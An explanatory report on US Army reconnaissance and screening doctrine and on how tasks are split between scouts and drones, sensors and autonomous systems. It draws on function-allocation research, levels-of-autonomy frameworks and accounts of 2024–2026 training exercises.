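# Dividing reconnaissance, screening and first contact between soldiers and autonomous systems

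## What reconnaissance, screening, contact and decisive action are

Reconnaissance is finding out where the enemy is and what the ground ahead is like. Security operations protect a larger force from surprise. For most of military history soldiers did both in person, on foot or horseback and later in light vehicles and helicopters, and the same soldiers were usually the first to meet the enemy. Armies have now begun to send small drones and ground robots ahead to do part of this work, so they need to decide which tasks machines can take over, which ones soldiers and machines have to share, and which ones commanders should keep for people.

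The US Army faces the question while also changing which units do the work. Its mobile and Stryker (wheeled armoured vehicle) brigades are losing their cavalry squadrons, the battalion-sized units that specialised in reconnaissance and security. Carrier, Christy and colleagues (2025), trainers at the Army's exercise centre in Hohenfels, Germany, accept the change in *Reconnaissance and Security After ARSTRUC*. But they report a gap in knowledge among the brigades that train there, and they insist that somebody still has to do reconnaissance and security.

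Most of the vocabulary for those tasks comes from U.S. Army field manuals, the official handbooks on how units fight, especially *Tactics* (2023). NATO allies use the same map symbols, but their governments may add their own restrictions and rules of engagement, so two armies using the same symbol may have different permission to shoot.

### Reconnaissance and security operations

The U.S. Army defines reconnaissance as a mission that uses visual observation or other detection methods to obtain information about an enemy's activities and resources, or about the terrain, weather and other features of an area. It differs from surveillance, which is steady and mostly passive observation. A camera on a mast above a crossroads does surveillance, while a patrol that visits three river crossings to find one that can bear a tank does reconnaissance. The patrol may also use surveillance along the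 way.

Good reconnaissance continues before, during and after a battle, and commanders never hold reconnaissance units in reserve. Scouts report what they do not find as carefully as what they do, because the commander may need to know that a valley is empty. They also stay free to move. A unit that cannot break out of a fight is called "decisively engaged", and it has stopped doing reconnaissance. Commanders therefore tell scouts in advance how much detail to collect, how much stealth to use, which enemy units to engage or bypass, and when to break off.

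Security operations give a protected force early and accurate warning, and the time and room to react. In doctrine, reconnaissance orients on the enemy and the ground, while security operations orient on the force, area or facility that needs protecting. This orientation determines where a unit goes. A patrol looking for an enemy artillery battery goes wherever the search leads, while a security force positions itself between the enemy and the main body (the larger force that carries out the main attack or defence) and moves when the main body moves.

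The two overlap, since a security force has to reconnoitre constantly to do its job. Carrier and colleagues see brigades plan to use the same drone for both and run into trouble, because their collection schedules treat drones as all-weather sensors that can fly around the clock. In winter exercises, cold cut the battery performance of one type to less than 67 per cent of the advertised figure, and operators also needed time to sleep.

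### Screen, guard and cover

Security operations differ mainly in how hard the security force must be able to fight. The table lists the three most important for a force in the field and the size of unit the U.S. Army would typically assign to each when protecting a division. A battalion or cavalry squadron has several hundred soldiers, a brigade several thousand, and a division ten thousand or more.

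| Task | What the main body gets | How the security force fights | Typical force for a division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Early warning | Destroys enemy scouts within its means, mainly with artillery and air support; otherwise fights only in self-defence | A cavalry squadron or a battalion |
| Guard | Time, and freedom from enemy ground observation and direct fire | Fights routinely, with enough strength to defeat, drive off or hold the enemy's leading units; relies on the main body's artillery | In front, a reinforced cavalry squadron or a brigade |
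| Cover | The same protection, but earlier | Fights independently of the main body, for longer and against larger forces, and often becomes decisively engaged | A reinforced brigade |

Every soldier in the security force is one fewer in the main body, so a commander picks the least demanding task that will do. A screen takes the fewest soldiers, but it never goes in front of a moving force, because an enemy can push through it and hit the troops behind. By this definition, a belt of drones flying ahead of an advancing brigade is doing reconnaissance or forms part of an advance guard, and is not a screen, though soldiers may well call it one. Carrier and colleagues complain that units use all three words loosely.

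A screening force has to watch continuously, usually from a chain of observation posts with overlapping views, while patrols cover the ground in between. A post needs at least two soldiers, who can run it for no more than 12 hours. Beyond that, it needs a squad or a scout section. Six posts therefore take at least a dozen soldiers for one afternoon, but 54 for two days if each is run by a nine-soldier infantry squad. Sensors and drones might reduce the number of soldiers needed. However, the U.S. Army describes aerial observers and sensor systems as "extremely useful" in its 2023 doctrine but does not count them as observation posts.

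A screen keeps watch to give warning. It reports every enemy element, on the ground or in the air, that tries to pass, and no ground element should get through undetected and unreported. Once it has found the enemy, it keeps contact, and one observation post may hand over the tracking of a moving column to the next. It also fights enemy scouts, which is called counterreconnaissance. It does this preferably with artillery, because a post that opens fire reveals its position.

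The screen has to fall back in good time. Posts under pressure report and ask to move to the next line. The screening force's commander decides when to shift from one line to another, but only the main-body commander decides when the screen may hand the fight over to the main body.

### Contact and the steps that follow it

Contact is any interaction between two forces, and it can run one way: a scout who watches a tank whose crew has not noticed him is in contact with the tank, while the tank is out of contact with him. The U.S. Army distinguishes nine forms:

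- direct: fire from ground weapons that need a line of sight, such as rifles and tank guns
- indirect: fire from artillery, mortars and rockets
- aerial: attack helicopters, armed drones and other combat aircraft
- visual: observation by eye or through a camera or thermal sight
- electromagnetic: radar, jamming and cyberspace activity
- obstacle: minefields, rivers and other barriers
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: weapons effects and industrial accidents alike
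- influence: attempts to shape what people believe and do, for instance through social media
- non-hostile: civilians, aid organisations and neutral forces

A single drone can create several of these forms of contact. Its camera makes visual contact, a warhead would add aerial contact, and its radio link may give the enemy electromagnetic contact with the operator. The forms also differ in how strongly they indicate an enemy. Someone under tank fire can assume an enemy is there. An alert from an electronic ground sensor may mean an enemy patrol or an animal, and the doctrine requires visual confirmation before anyone treats it as the enemy.

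After contact, leaders at every level from squad to division follow a sequence called actions on contact. First the unit reacts. If the enemy has opened fire, the soldiers in contact carry out a rehearsed drill and report at once; if the enemy has not noticed them, they move out of view. Next the unit develops the situation by finding out how large the enemy force is, what it is doing, which way it faces and what it probably intends. Then the leader decides whether to attack, bypass, defend, delay or withdraw. Finally, the unit carries out the decision and reports it.

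At the third step, a leader whose choice fits the higher commander's intent can usually act without asking. He needs approval if the action requires extra resources, falls outside that intent, sets the conditions for the higher unit's next move or changes the higher unit's plan. Standing orders can approve some actions in advance, and the higher commander can always overrule him. A company completes all the steps quickly, but a brigade or division takes longer because it has a wider front to understand.

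Commanders have long sought to make contact with the smallest possible element so that the rest of the force stays free to move. The U.S. Army's 2025 operations manual added sensors and uncrewed systems to that guidance, according to the Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026).

### Decisive action

The Army calls reconnaissance and security enabling operations, which create the conditions for success but do not decide the outcome alone. Decisive action here means the step they prepare for, when a commander commits the main body to attack, seize or hold. New Army guidance from October 2026 ties that step to troops on the ground. Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026) includes the statement that only ground manoeuvre can seize what an enemy holds and then secure it. This is the Army's view of its own purpose,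 not a test result.

In the 2010s, the U.S. Army used "decisive action" to mean combining offence, defence and stability tasks, rather than an assault. Stability tasks include restoring order and essential services among civilians. The Army's *Reconnaissance and Security Operations* (2015) uses the idea throughout and describes carrying out all three kinds of task simultaneously.

### Remote, automated, autonomous and AI-enabled

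An uncrewed system has nobody aboard, but either a person or the machine may make its decisions. A person directs a remotely controlled system over a radio link or cable as it works. An automated system gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger. An autonomous system adapts its actions to what its sensors detect and needs no human input during its task. An AI-enabled system relies on a model trained on data for part of its work, whatever the degree of human control. For example, a remotely flown drone may use such a model, and an automated sensor can work without one.

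Scouting offers examples of remote-controlled, automated, autonomous and AI-enabled systems. *Mastering the sUAS-Enabled Break-Contact Drill* (Roubideaux, 2026) describes a scout section with its own team of drone operators, who prepare, launch, recover and repair small aircraft. Remote control keeps people near the enemy, so the whole section must be able to break contact while its reconnaissance continues. The ground sensor that an animal can set off is automated. A robot ordered to search a wood and report vehicles, choosing its own way round fallen trees, would be autonomous. AI-enabled software processed 25,000 battlefield reports during a brigade exercise in Louisiana in April 2026 to give commanders a clearer picture. The account of the exercise in *US Army's 101st Airborne Tested a Robotic Combined Arms Breach at JRTC* (News Anyway, 2026) relies largely on the brigade's own commander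 and includes no independent measure of how accurate the picture was.

Reports of trials often use "robot" for machines that soldiers are operating. Soldiers operated the Hunter Wolf ground vehicle in the Louisiana exercise. In the Fort Bragg trial described in Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026), soldiers planned the flight routes and operated the drones. These are only a few examples, but it is sensible to assume a human operator until a report explains what the machine did without one. The label can also mislead because a single machine may do some things by itself and not others. For example, a weapon may track a target by itself but still need a person's permission to fire. This is one reason why engineers have built scales of autonomy and why it helps to ask about each function separately.

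### One event on an open flank

Suppose a brigade is preparing to attack north and its eastern flank is open. A reconnaissance company screens that flank from observation posts 10 kilometres out, with a second line ready at 5 kilometres. A ground sensor beside a forest track 15 kilometres out sends an alert. All the figures here are invented.

The sergeant at the nearest post has to judge whether the alert is worth investigating, because deer and farmers set off sensors too. He has a drone sent up. Using an alert from one sensor to direct a better one to the place is called cueing. The operator's display shows eight tracked vehicles heading west, and the sergeant has to judge whose they are and what kind. He decides that they are enemy armour and reports their number, position and direction five minutes after the alert.

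The post stays hidden and keeps watching. At company headquarters, the commander must decide whether these are scouts or the front of an attack. He should try to destroy scouts, but a large attacking force would overrun him if he stood and fought. He must also decide whether the artillery should fire now. Shelling will slow the column, but its commander will then know that someone has seen him. The company commander asks for fire.

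At 30 kilometres an hour, the column needs 30 minutes to reach the brigade, and five of those have already passed. The brigade's reserve needs 20 minutes to get into a blocking position, so the brigade commander has five minutes to decide. If the artillery slows the column to 20 kilometres an hour, it will need 37.5 minutes to cover the remaining 12.5 kilometres, and the commander will have 17.5 minutes to decide.

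The vehicles are now close to the posts. The soldiers there may lose track of the column if they leave too early, but they may not get away if they wait too long. The brigade's orders are to move when armour comes within two kilometres, but somebody has to judge that distance through smoke and trees. The company commander orders the posts back to the second line while the drone keeps the column in view.

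The brigade commander has to make the hardest judgement, which is whether this is the main threat. He can commit his reserve only once. He sends it east and tells the screen where to hand over the fight. That order is the decisive action in the chain because it sends part of the main body to hold ground. If the eight vehicles were a feint, the reserve will be on the wrong road when the real attack arrives, even though every report from the screen was prompt and correct.

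## Levels of autonomy and ways of dividing tasks

On the brigade's open flank, a sensor raised the alert and a drone supplied the picture, while soldiers interpreted it and decided what to do. The same equipment would allow other divisions of the work. Psychologists and engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which tasks people do, which machines do and which they share. They have been developing tools for it since 1951, mostly for air traffic control, aircraft and industrial plants, and armies have borrowed the vocabulary. The tools describe a division of work well but are much less useful for choosing one.

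### Fitts's list

Fitts (1951) edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report in which ten American psychologists considered how people and machines should share the control of air traffic. It contains eleven comparisons, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*:

- People did better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement.
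- Machines did better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning from rules to conclusions (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

Read literally, Fitts's list assigns each task to whichever does it better, the soldier or the machine. A machine would watch a forest track all night, and a sergeant would judge whether the vehicles on it were the start of an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, though parts of the list are out of date. For example, a thermal camera can now detect a warm engine that no sentry could see in the dark. Fitts's group expected changes like this and warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build.

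The bigger difficulty is that skill is only one reason to assign a task to a person or a machine. The list leaves out fatigue, motivation, safety and the organisation around the task, as well as tasks that neither people nor machines do well. A computer may aim a gun more accurately than a soldier, but that has no bearing on who should decide to fire.

The 1951 report also included the view that people are extremely poor monitors of machines, so designers might do better to give the monitoring to machines. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, predicted in his foreword that some readers would dispute this. If the view is right, it is a problem for armies, because automation often leaves a soldier to watch a machine that is nearly always right and notice when it is wrong.

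De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a theory that explains which tasks people end up automating, rather than as a method for designing a particular system. The defence is fair, but commanders most need to know which tasks they should automate in a screening mission, and a theory of what people usually automate cannot settle that.

### The ten levels

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels for how much of a task a machine does, rather than assigning the whole task to a person or a machine. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) reproduce the levels in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*.

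| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
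| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

If the operator does not answer, a machine at level 5 does nothing, whereas a machine at level 6 goes ahead. Suppose a weapon at level 6 marks eight vehicles at once and allows 30 seconds for a veto. An operator who needs 15 seconds to examine each vehicle can check only two. The weapon acts on the other six and he finds out afterwards, which is level 7 in practice, even though the designers built it for level 6.

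The scale is also hard to apply to a machine that does more than one task. A reconnaissance drone might fly its route at level 7, suggest a label for each vehicle at level 4, and wait for approval to search new areas at level 5. The average, 5.3, doesn't describe how the drone performs any of these tasks.

### A separate level for each function

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer sets a level of automation for each. *What to Automate* (2013) uses "type" for the function that a machine supports and "level" for how control is divided within that function.

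Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), draws on this work to offer a rule of thumb that filtering information is a good candidate for automation, while choosing an action with important consequences usually needs human oversight.

The next table applies the four functions to a screen. Each of the six tasks contains all four, so even "automated detection" is an incomplete description. The division shown is one example, and other choices are possible in almost every cell.

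| Task | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Sensors watch the track continuously | Software discards likely false alarms | Software suggests where to look; operator approves | Drone flies there |
| Classifying | Drone takes closer images | Software suggests a label; sergeant checks it | Sergeant decides whether to treat the vehicles as enemy | Software marks them on the map |
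| Reporting | Software gathers number, position and direction | Software drafts the report | Sergeant releases it | Radio sends it |
| Tracking | Camera follows the column | Software matches vehicles before and after they pass behind trees | Software proposes a handover to another drone; operator can veto it | Drones change places |
| Falling back | Drone measures the distance to the column | Software estimates when it will reach the limit | Company commander orders the move | Soldiers drive back; drone stays |
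| Engaging | Drone supplies the location | Software suggests what the target is; soldiers identify it | Authorised commander decides | Gun crew fires |

Most entries in the "deciding" column are people, in line with the rule of thumb, but this gives them less control than it appears to. Suppose the sensors raise 200 alerts in a night, and four come from different enemy patrols. The software discards 180 alerts, including one of the four. The sergeant examines the remaining 20 and judges every one correctly. One patrol still gets past him, and a review of his decisions would find no mistake, because the software discarded that alert before he could see it.

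Experimental evidence supports setting levels by function, though it does not fully fit the rule of thumb. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports simulation trials in which 30 people used various levels of automation that sometimes failed. Automating how a task was carried out helped performance most in normal conditions, but people who no longer did the task themselves recovered worse after a failure. Automating the choice between options reduced their workload and improved their understanding of the situation, but barely improved performance. A simulation with 30 people is weak evidence about soldiers under fire, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that keeping the decision for a person also keeps that person best informed.

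### In, on and out of the loop

Military discussions more often use a shorter scale. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act until the person approves. A person on the loop supervises a machine that acts by itself, and can stop it. When people are out of the loop, the machine acts and no one can intervene. These three arrangements correspond roughly to level 5, level 6 and the levels above 6, although someone who hears of a level 7 action quickly enough may still be able to stop the next one.

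The terms are useful only when attached to a function. In the table, the sergeant is in the loop for reporting, the operator is on the loop for handing a track from one drone to another, and everyone is out of the loop when software discards an alert, so all three terms apply to the same screen. "A human is in the loop" also describes both a soldier who found a tank through binoculars and chose to fire, and a soldier who pressed "approve" on a target that software had found, labelled and moved to the top of a list.

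The meaning of "human in the loop" also varies. Gao and colleagues use it for systems in which a person steps in when the software has low confidence in its output. A weapon that fired without human approval at every target it identified with high confidence could meet that description, but most officers would understand the phrase to mean nearly the opposite.

### Why the same level can carry different risks

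A camera and a gun can both work at level 7, acting on an alert and then informing the operator. The camera turns towards the source of the alert, while the gun fires at it. If each receives 50 alerts a day and has an error rate of two per cent, each makes one mistake a day. The camera wastes a minute on a deer, during which an enemy scout might slip past, whereas the gun may hit a farmer's tractor or a friendly patrol. The gun's prompt report to the operator, which makes it level 7 rather than level 8, comes too late to prevent the mistake.

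Which step the machine performs also matters. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compare a system that tracks a target a person has already identified with one that finds a target and hands the tracking to a person. Each system automates one step, but Lundgren and Wood regard the first as much less fraught, because a person has established what the target is from their own understanding of the situation. With the second, a person may carefully track a vehicle that the system wrongly identified as a target.

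### The case against levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that levels focus designers on the machine, when they need to decide how people and computers will share the thinking, which may vary by mission phase and rank. Barnes and colleagues note that the board also warned against "brittle" systems, which harm the wider mission because they do not fit the rest of the force. A drone that tracks perfectly but cannot pass a position to the artillery would be brittle in this sense, and its level of autonomy would not show the problem.

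The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, as summarised by Gao and colleagues, argues that more automation need not mean less human control, and he puts the two on separate axes. A drone that flies itself but returns as soon as its operator recalls it scores high on both, while a self-flying drone that cannot receive a recall scores high only on automation.

Levels of autonomy do not identify who is responsible for the result. The engineer David Kaber discusses this criticism, among others, in a review covered by EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. If an operator at level 6 runs out of time to veto a bad strike, the level does not show whether the operator, the officer who set the time limit or the manufacturer is at fault. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on how people process information may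 not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want researchers to spend less time on artificial tasks and more on the problems of real operating environments.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods go further and reject function allocation itself, including Fitts's list. They object to the idea of substitution, which assumes that a machine can take over a task and leave everything else unchanged. In their view, people and computers do not have fixed strengths and weaknesses, because automating a task changes the work that people still have to do. One example of this new work is checking that the machine is working properly, according to an abstract from the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* listed on MetaTOC.

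If six cameras replace the dozen soldiers at six observation posts in a screen, and each camera raises ten alerts an hour that take two minutes each to check, the checking takes 120 minutes every hour, or full-time work for two soldiers. On a windy day with 30 alerts an hour from each camera, it takes six soldiers. Others have to change batteries and find out whether a camera that raises no alerts is broken or the valley is empty. The cameras probably still reduce the number of soldiers needed, but by fewer than twelve, and by less in bad conditions.

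Dekker and Woods recommend that designers stop asking who does what and work on making automated systems good "team players". Design by interdependence follows the same thinking, and the designer asks what the person and the machine need from each other to do the task together. In tracking, for example, the sergeant needs a warning when the software has low confidence that the vehicle leaving the wood is the one that entered it, and the drone needs the sergeant's instruction on which vehicle to follow if the column splits. An allocation table that assigns tracking to the machine would omit both messages.

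Pairing people with machines does not guarantee a better result, though. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which combinations of people and AI did not, on average, beat the better of the two working alone. The combinations showed greater gains in creating content than in making decisions. In the 30-person simulation, too, people and software did worse when they generated options together than either did alone. Neither result comes from combat, but a commander should want evidence before assuming that a soldier with a machine will judge better than a soldier alone.

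### What the defenders answer

De Winter and Dodou point out that the more detailed methods that followed Fitts's list tend to cover narrow applications, and that researchers have tried many of them only in laboratories. Although interdependence can improve how tasks are allocated, whoever writes the orders for a screen must still name the person who releases reports and the person who may call for fire.

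The other reply is to keep levels of autonomy but never use them alone. In 2015 Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz were already urging people to speak of autonomous functions rather than autonomous vehicles. Lundgren and Wood turn this idea into a template for definitions in their draft of November 2026. They start with a basic definition of an autonomous weapon, then add the level of autonomy, the functions that have it and, where it matters, whether the weapon targets people or objects. "An autonomous weapon" might become "an anti-vehicle weapon with level 7 autonomy in tracking and level 5 in engaging".

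Lundgren and Wood's template answers the complaint that a single number hides what a machine does, because it would separate the camera from the gun, and the tracker from the finder. However, they leave the scale open, so two governments could both write "level 5" and mean different things unless they first agreed on a scale. The template also has no place for the new work that automation creates. It is meant to describe systems, and Lundgren and Wood deliberately take no position on which ones armies should be allowed to use. Whether a weapon ought to have level 5 autonomy in engaging depends on the consequences of error, the time available and the law.

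### Fixed allocation and allocation that changes

The divisions described so far give each task one level of autonomy for the whole mission. *What to Automate* attributes many of automation's losses in efficiency, performance and safety to designers fixing the type and level in advance. A fixed division has a military advantage, since soldiers can rehearse it and everyone knows who is doing what. But an operator who can approve every drone movement on a quiet night may not keep up when a column appears.

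If the division of tasks can change during the mission, somebody or something has to trigger the change. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls the power to decide when automation takes over "invocation authority". Barnes and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for changing control. The table compares them with fixed allocation, using invented examples from a screening mission.

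| Arrangement | Who triggers a change | Example on a screen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nobody, until designers or commanders revise the plan | Operator always approves drone movements | Cannot relieve an overloaded operator |
| Adjustable | The person, during the mission | Operator calls up a prepared "follow that column" routine | Operator must remember to do it when busiest |
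| Adaptive | The system, when it detects an emergency or signs of overload | Drones move without approval once alerts pass a set number | Operator may not notice that control has shifted |
| Mixed-initiative | Either, with decisions shared as events unfold | Software proposes a new search area; operator changes it | Each may wait for the other |

In the adaptive arrangement, the operator agrees before the mission to what Barnes and colleagues call a contract, which sets out when the system's decision takes precedence and when the operator's does. They give the example of missile defence, where an operator can override the system until a critical time limit, after which it acts automatically. When a drone is about to hit a tree, there is no time to consult the operator, so the system acts on its own. A person can also take back control in an emergency, for instance to stop an attack on friendly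 troops.

The same trigger may need to increase a system's authority over one function but not another. If jamming cuts the radio link, a reconnaissance drone needs more authority over its flight because it has to fly home or continue its search without help, but it should not gain more authority over weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which Barnes and colleagues quote, said that if an uncrewed platform lost communications, its semi-autonomous weapons must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. An order to "go autonomous if the link fails" would not distinguish between flight and weapons.

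One sensible rule for a screen would let any soldier reduce a machine's authority to use force, but let only a commander with the authority to order that fire increase it. The rule would need an exception for systems such as automatic missile defences, because if a nervous soldier switches one off when a missile is ten seconds away, nobody may have time to switch it back on.

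## Screening with drones, sensors and scouts

Screening looks like an easy task to give to machines. Most of it is watching, which tires people, and it puts small groups of soldiers a long way from help. The argument for replacing scouts with sensors has three premises:

1. A screen exists to give warning.
2. Machines can watch farther than scouts can, at less risk to soldiers.
3. A screen needs nothing else that scouts do.

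If all three are true, a commander can screen with drones and ground sensors and use the scouts elsewhere. The U.S. Army has not gone that far, but it has closed many of its specialist scouting units while buying drones in large numbers. Its recent exercises are therefore a fair test of the argument.

### From cavalry squadrons to reconnaissance companies

In February 2024 the Army announced that it would close the cavalry squadrons of Stryker and infantry brigades based in the continental United States. It also decided to shrink the infantry brigades' weapons companies to platoons (Army Times, *Here are the winners and losers in US Army's force structure change*, 2024). The cuts are continuing. The Pennsylvania National Guard closed a squadron in March 2026 (Rhen, *2-104th Cavalry deactivated*, 2026), and Virginia's closed another in August.

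Light brigades lost their cavalry, and Parrott (2025), in *Reconnaissance in the Light Brigade Combat Team*, points out that they also lost their military intelligence company, including its drone platoon. A brigade commander who needed reconnaissance had to borrow scouts from one of the brigade's battalions, which left that battalion with fewer soldiers for its own fight.

To fill the gap, brigades set up multifunctional reconnaissance companies, which combine scouts with drone operators and electronic warfare soldiers, who locate and jam enemy radios and radars. In *The MFRC and the Future of Army Reconnaissance*, Wiley (2025), an instructor on the Army's course for reconnaissance leaders, found that every such company is different and that no doctrine defines how to use them. The table compares two real companies with two proposals. Defense One's *Army puts new unit loaded with cutting-edge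 tech to the test* described the first company during an exercise in August 2024, and the U.S. Army's *Bridging the Reconnaissance Gap* contains the Stryker proposal.

| Company | Scouts | Drones and electronic warfare | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, 2024 | Three platoons, each with up to six short-range drones | One combined platoon | A platoon with ground robots and more drones |
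| 3rd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, 2026 | One platoon | One platoon for each | A platoon with anti-tank missiles |
| Proposal for a Stryker brigade | Three platoons | An electronic warfare section | A chemical reconnaissance platoon |
| Parrott's proposal for a light brigade | Four teams of eight to ten | Both inside each team | A platoon with attack drones and longer-range reconnaissance drones |

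The 2nd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division formed its own company after losing its cavalry. Three of the company's officers, including a former commander, describe the lessons they learned there in *Drone Dominance in Contact* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). Its scouts cleared some objectives in 30 minutes with a small drone called the Vesper, instead of the hours a search on foot would have taken. Spare parts then ran out, and in the 90 days before a major exercise in August 2025 the company could pay to repair only three of its six Vespers. The shortage left nearly 85 per cent of them unfit to fly, and the company could not watch areas of interest or check the sources of enemy radio signals.

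The brigade also learned that first-person-view drones, which an operator flies through goggles, work well as weapons but make poor scouts, because they are noisy, hover badly, and have poor cameras and short-lived batteries. The size of a brigade's drone fleet is therefore a poor guide to how much it can observe.

The Army has not fully replaced cavalry with drones. In August 2026 its acting chief of staff ordered an experimental drone battalion of 600 paratroopers in Europe to return to ordinary infantry work. The Los Angeles Times' *Army will shut down a unit in Europe* (2026) linked the order to a wider "back-to-basics" overhaul.

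### Is warning enough?

Doctrine only partly supports the first premise, because a screening force also destroys enemy scouts when it can. A line of cameras that could only warn the commander would not stop those scouts from getting close enough to study the main body.

A defender of the argument can reply that a screen does most of its killing with artillery, and that a drone can pass a target's position to the guns as well as a soldier can. The 2024 exercise gives this reply some support. One platoon's drone found three enemy guns in a field, and brigade headquarters arranged a simulated rocket strike on them. The company's commander told Defense One that the brigade destroyed 29 pieces of enemy equipment within a day of landing, and that small drones directed every strike. A reporter spent five days with the company, but the count comes from the commander.

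A drone sent to find guns is no longer watching the flank. Carrier and colleagues note that a few drones cannot be used to work out what the enemy is doing, locate targets and check the results of strikes all at once, or even in close sequence. Wiley has a similar worry about whole companies. The one he observed, from the 101st's 1st Brigade, was good at destroying important targets, and he warns that this can leave too little capacity for answering the brigade commander's questions. Strikes are also easier to count than the results of watching a flank all night when nothing happens. A commander who wants warning most has to reserve some drones for it and refuse requests to use them for anything else.

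A warning also has to reach him. In the 2024 exercise, the company could not stream its drone footage to commanders or artillery units, though the 10th Mountain brigade managed to send a drone's picture to a phone on its commander's chest. The problem remained two years after the first exercise. At a large Army experiment in July 2026, no soldier interviewed for DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) said that the drones they tested were on the new command network, and some did not know whether they were. Such a screen probably still depends on a soldier using radio or text messages to describe what he sees.

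### The April 2026 rotation at Fort Polk

The second premise, that machines watch farther at less risk, had its most ambitious test so far in April 2026, when the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took more than 500 drones to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. They included 228 one-way attack drones, about 150 of which the division had built. The brigade fought the centre's resident opposing force, known as Geronimo, for ten days and ended with live-fire training that included a robotic breach of a trench. Most of what the public knows comes from the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell. Wright (2026) published the transcript of his interview with reporters in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*. Bell had an obvious interest in the brigade looking good, and there is no published independent check of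 his account.

Bell sent scouts even though his brigade had 500 drones. Marine Corps tilt-rotor aircraft flew his reconnaissance company into the exercise area, where the scouts worked 7, 10 or 15 kilometres in front of the rifle companies. They drew the enemy away, helped the brigade prepare its defence and found targets for it. An armoured column moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 7 kilometres in 14 minutes and 15 kilometres in half an hour, so the farthest scouts could give about twice as much warning as the nearest.

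Bell's choice is some evidence that drones and sensors can't replace scouts, but it doesn't prove it. He had a reconnaissance company to test, and he would probably have sent it forward even if the drones could have done the job alone. A fairer comparison would run the same defence twice, once with scouts and once with only drones and sensors, and measure how much warning the brigade received each time.

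A ground robot more clearly freed soldiers for other work. Bell mounted a machine gun on the robot, a Hunter Wolf, and used it to help guard a battery of howitzers that he expected Geronimo to hunt. Its sensors worked in all weather and covered ground where the battalion had no soldiers. Bell could then use some of the guards for wider security and later for the attack, though he did not say how many. Soldiers operated the robot, so the brigade freed fewer people overall than it took off guard duty.

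Guarding guns is also easier to automate than screening. The battery stays in one place for a while, its defenders can study the approaches, and help is close by. A screen several kilometres out has none of these advantages for long. If a robot there breaks down or loses its link, someone may have to cross dangerous ground to reach it.

The brigade's drones produced one report every 35 seconds, day and night, for a total of 25,000 that its software had to process. With more sensors, headquarters therefore had to watch the reports as well, because a real warning could be lost among thousands of routine ones.

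### The scouts' trials in the Mojave

Three months later, scouts from the 4th Squadron, 10th Cavalry Regiment tried several drones at Project Convergence Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin, California, from 20 to 29 July 2026. It was the largest event in the Army's main series of technology experiments, with over 9,700 participants, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*. The squadron was testing a reconnaissance force for a whole division. Army Times' *Army sunsets legendary Buffalo Soldiers unit* (2026) reported that the squadron held its final formation during the exercise and was set to deactivate on 29 July.

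The scouts liked the extra reach. They normally leave their Bradley armoured vehicles and go ahead on foot to find targets, but here they could launch a drone from behind a ridge to look at the ground before sending the vehicles up. One corporal told DefenseScoop that they did not have to dismount as much. A lieutenant whose platoon was down to one Bradley and a few soldiers on foot set up a drone in a corner of the valley and destroyed passing vehicles without showing himself. These accounts support the second premise because in each, a drone went where a soldier would otherwise have gone.

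The drones flew much shorter distances than their makers advertise. Anduril lists a range of more than 12 miles (19 kilometres) for its Bolt-M, but the sergeant who used it had flown it less than half that far. The advertised range may still be accurate. The scouts shared airspace with the division's other aircraft and had only short windows for flying, so they chose to make more flights rather than longer ones. Desert ridges and competing radio signals also cut the range. Whatever the reason for the shorter flights, they limit how far out a commander can screen with drones.

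Weight limited how long the scouts could watch. On the first day, one team tried to carry a Neros Archer drone in its case, with 11 batteries, to an observation post. "Everyone was drained," one member said, and they settled on two batteries. Scouts considered leaving a marksman's rifle behind to make room, but kept their heavier anti-tank weapons. The maker of another drone, the Rogue 1, recommends a load of about 14 kilograms for two aircraft and their controls, on top of everything else a soldier carries.

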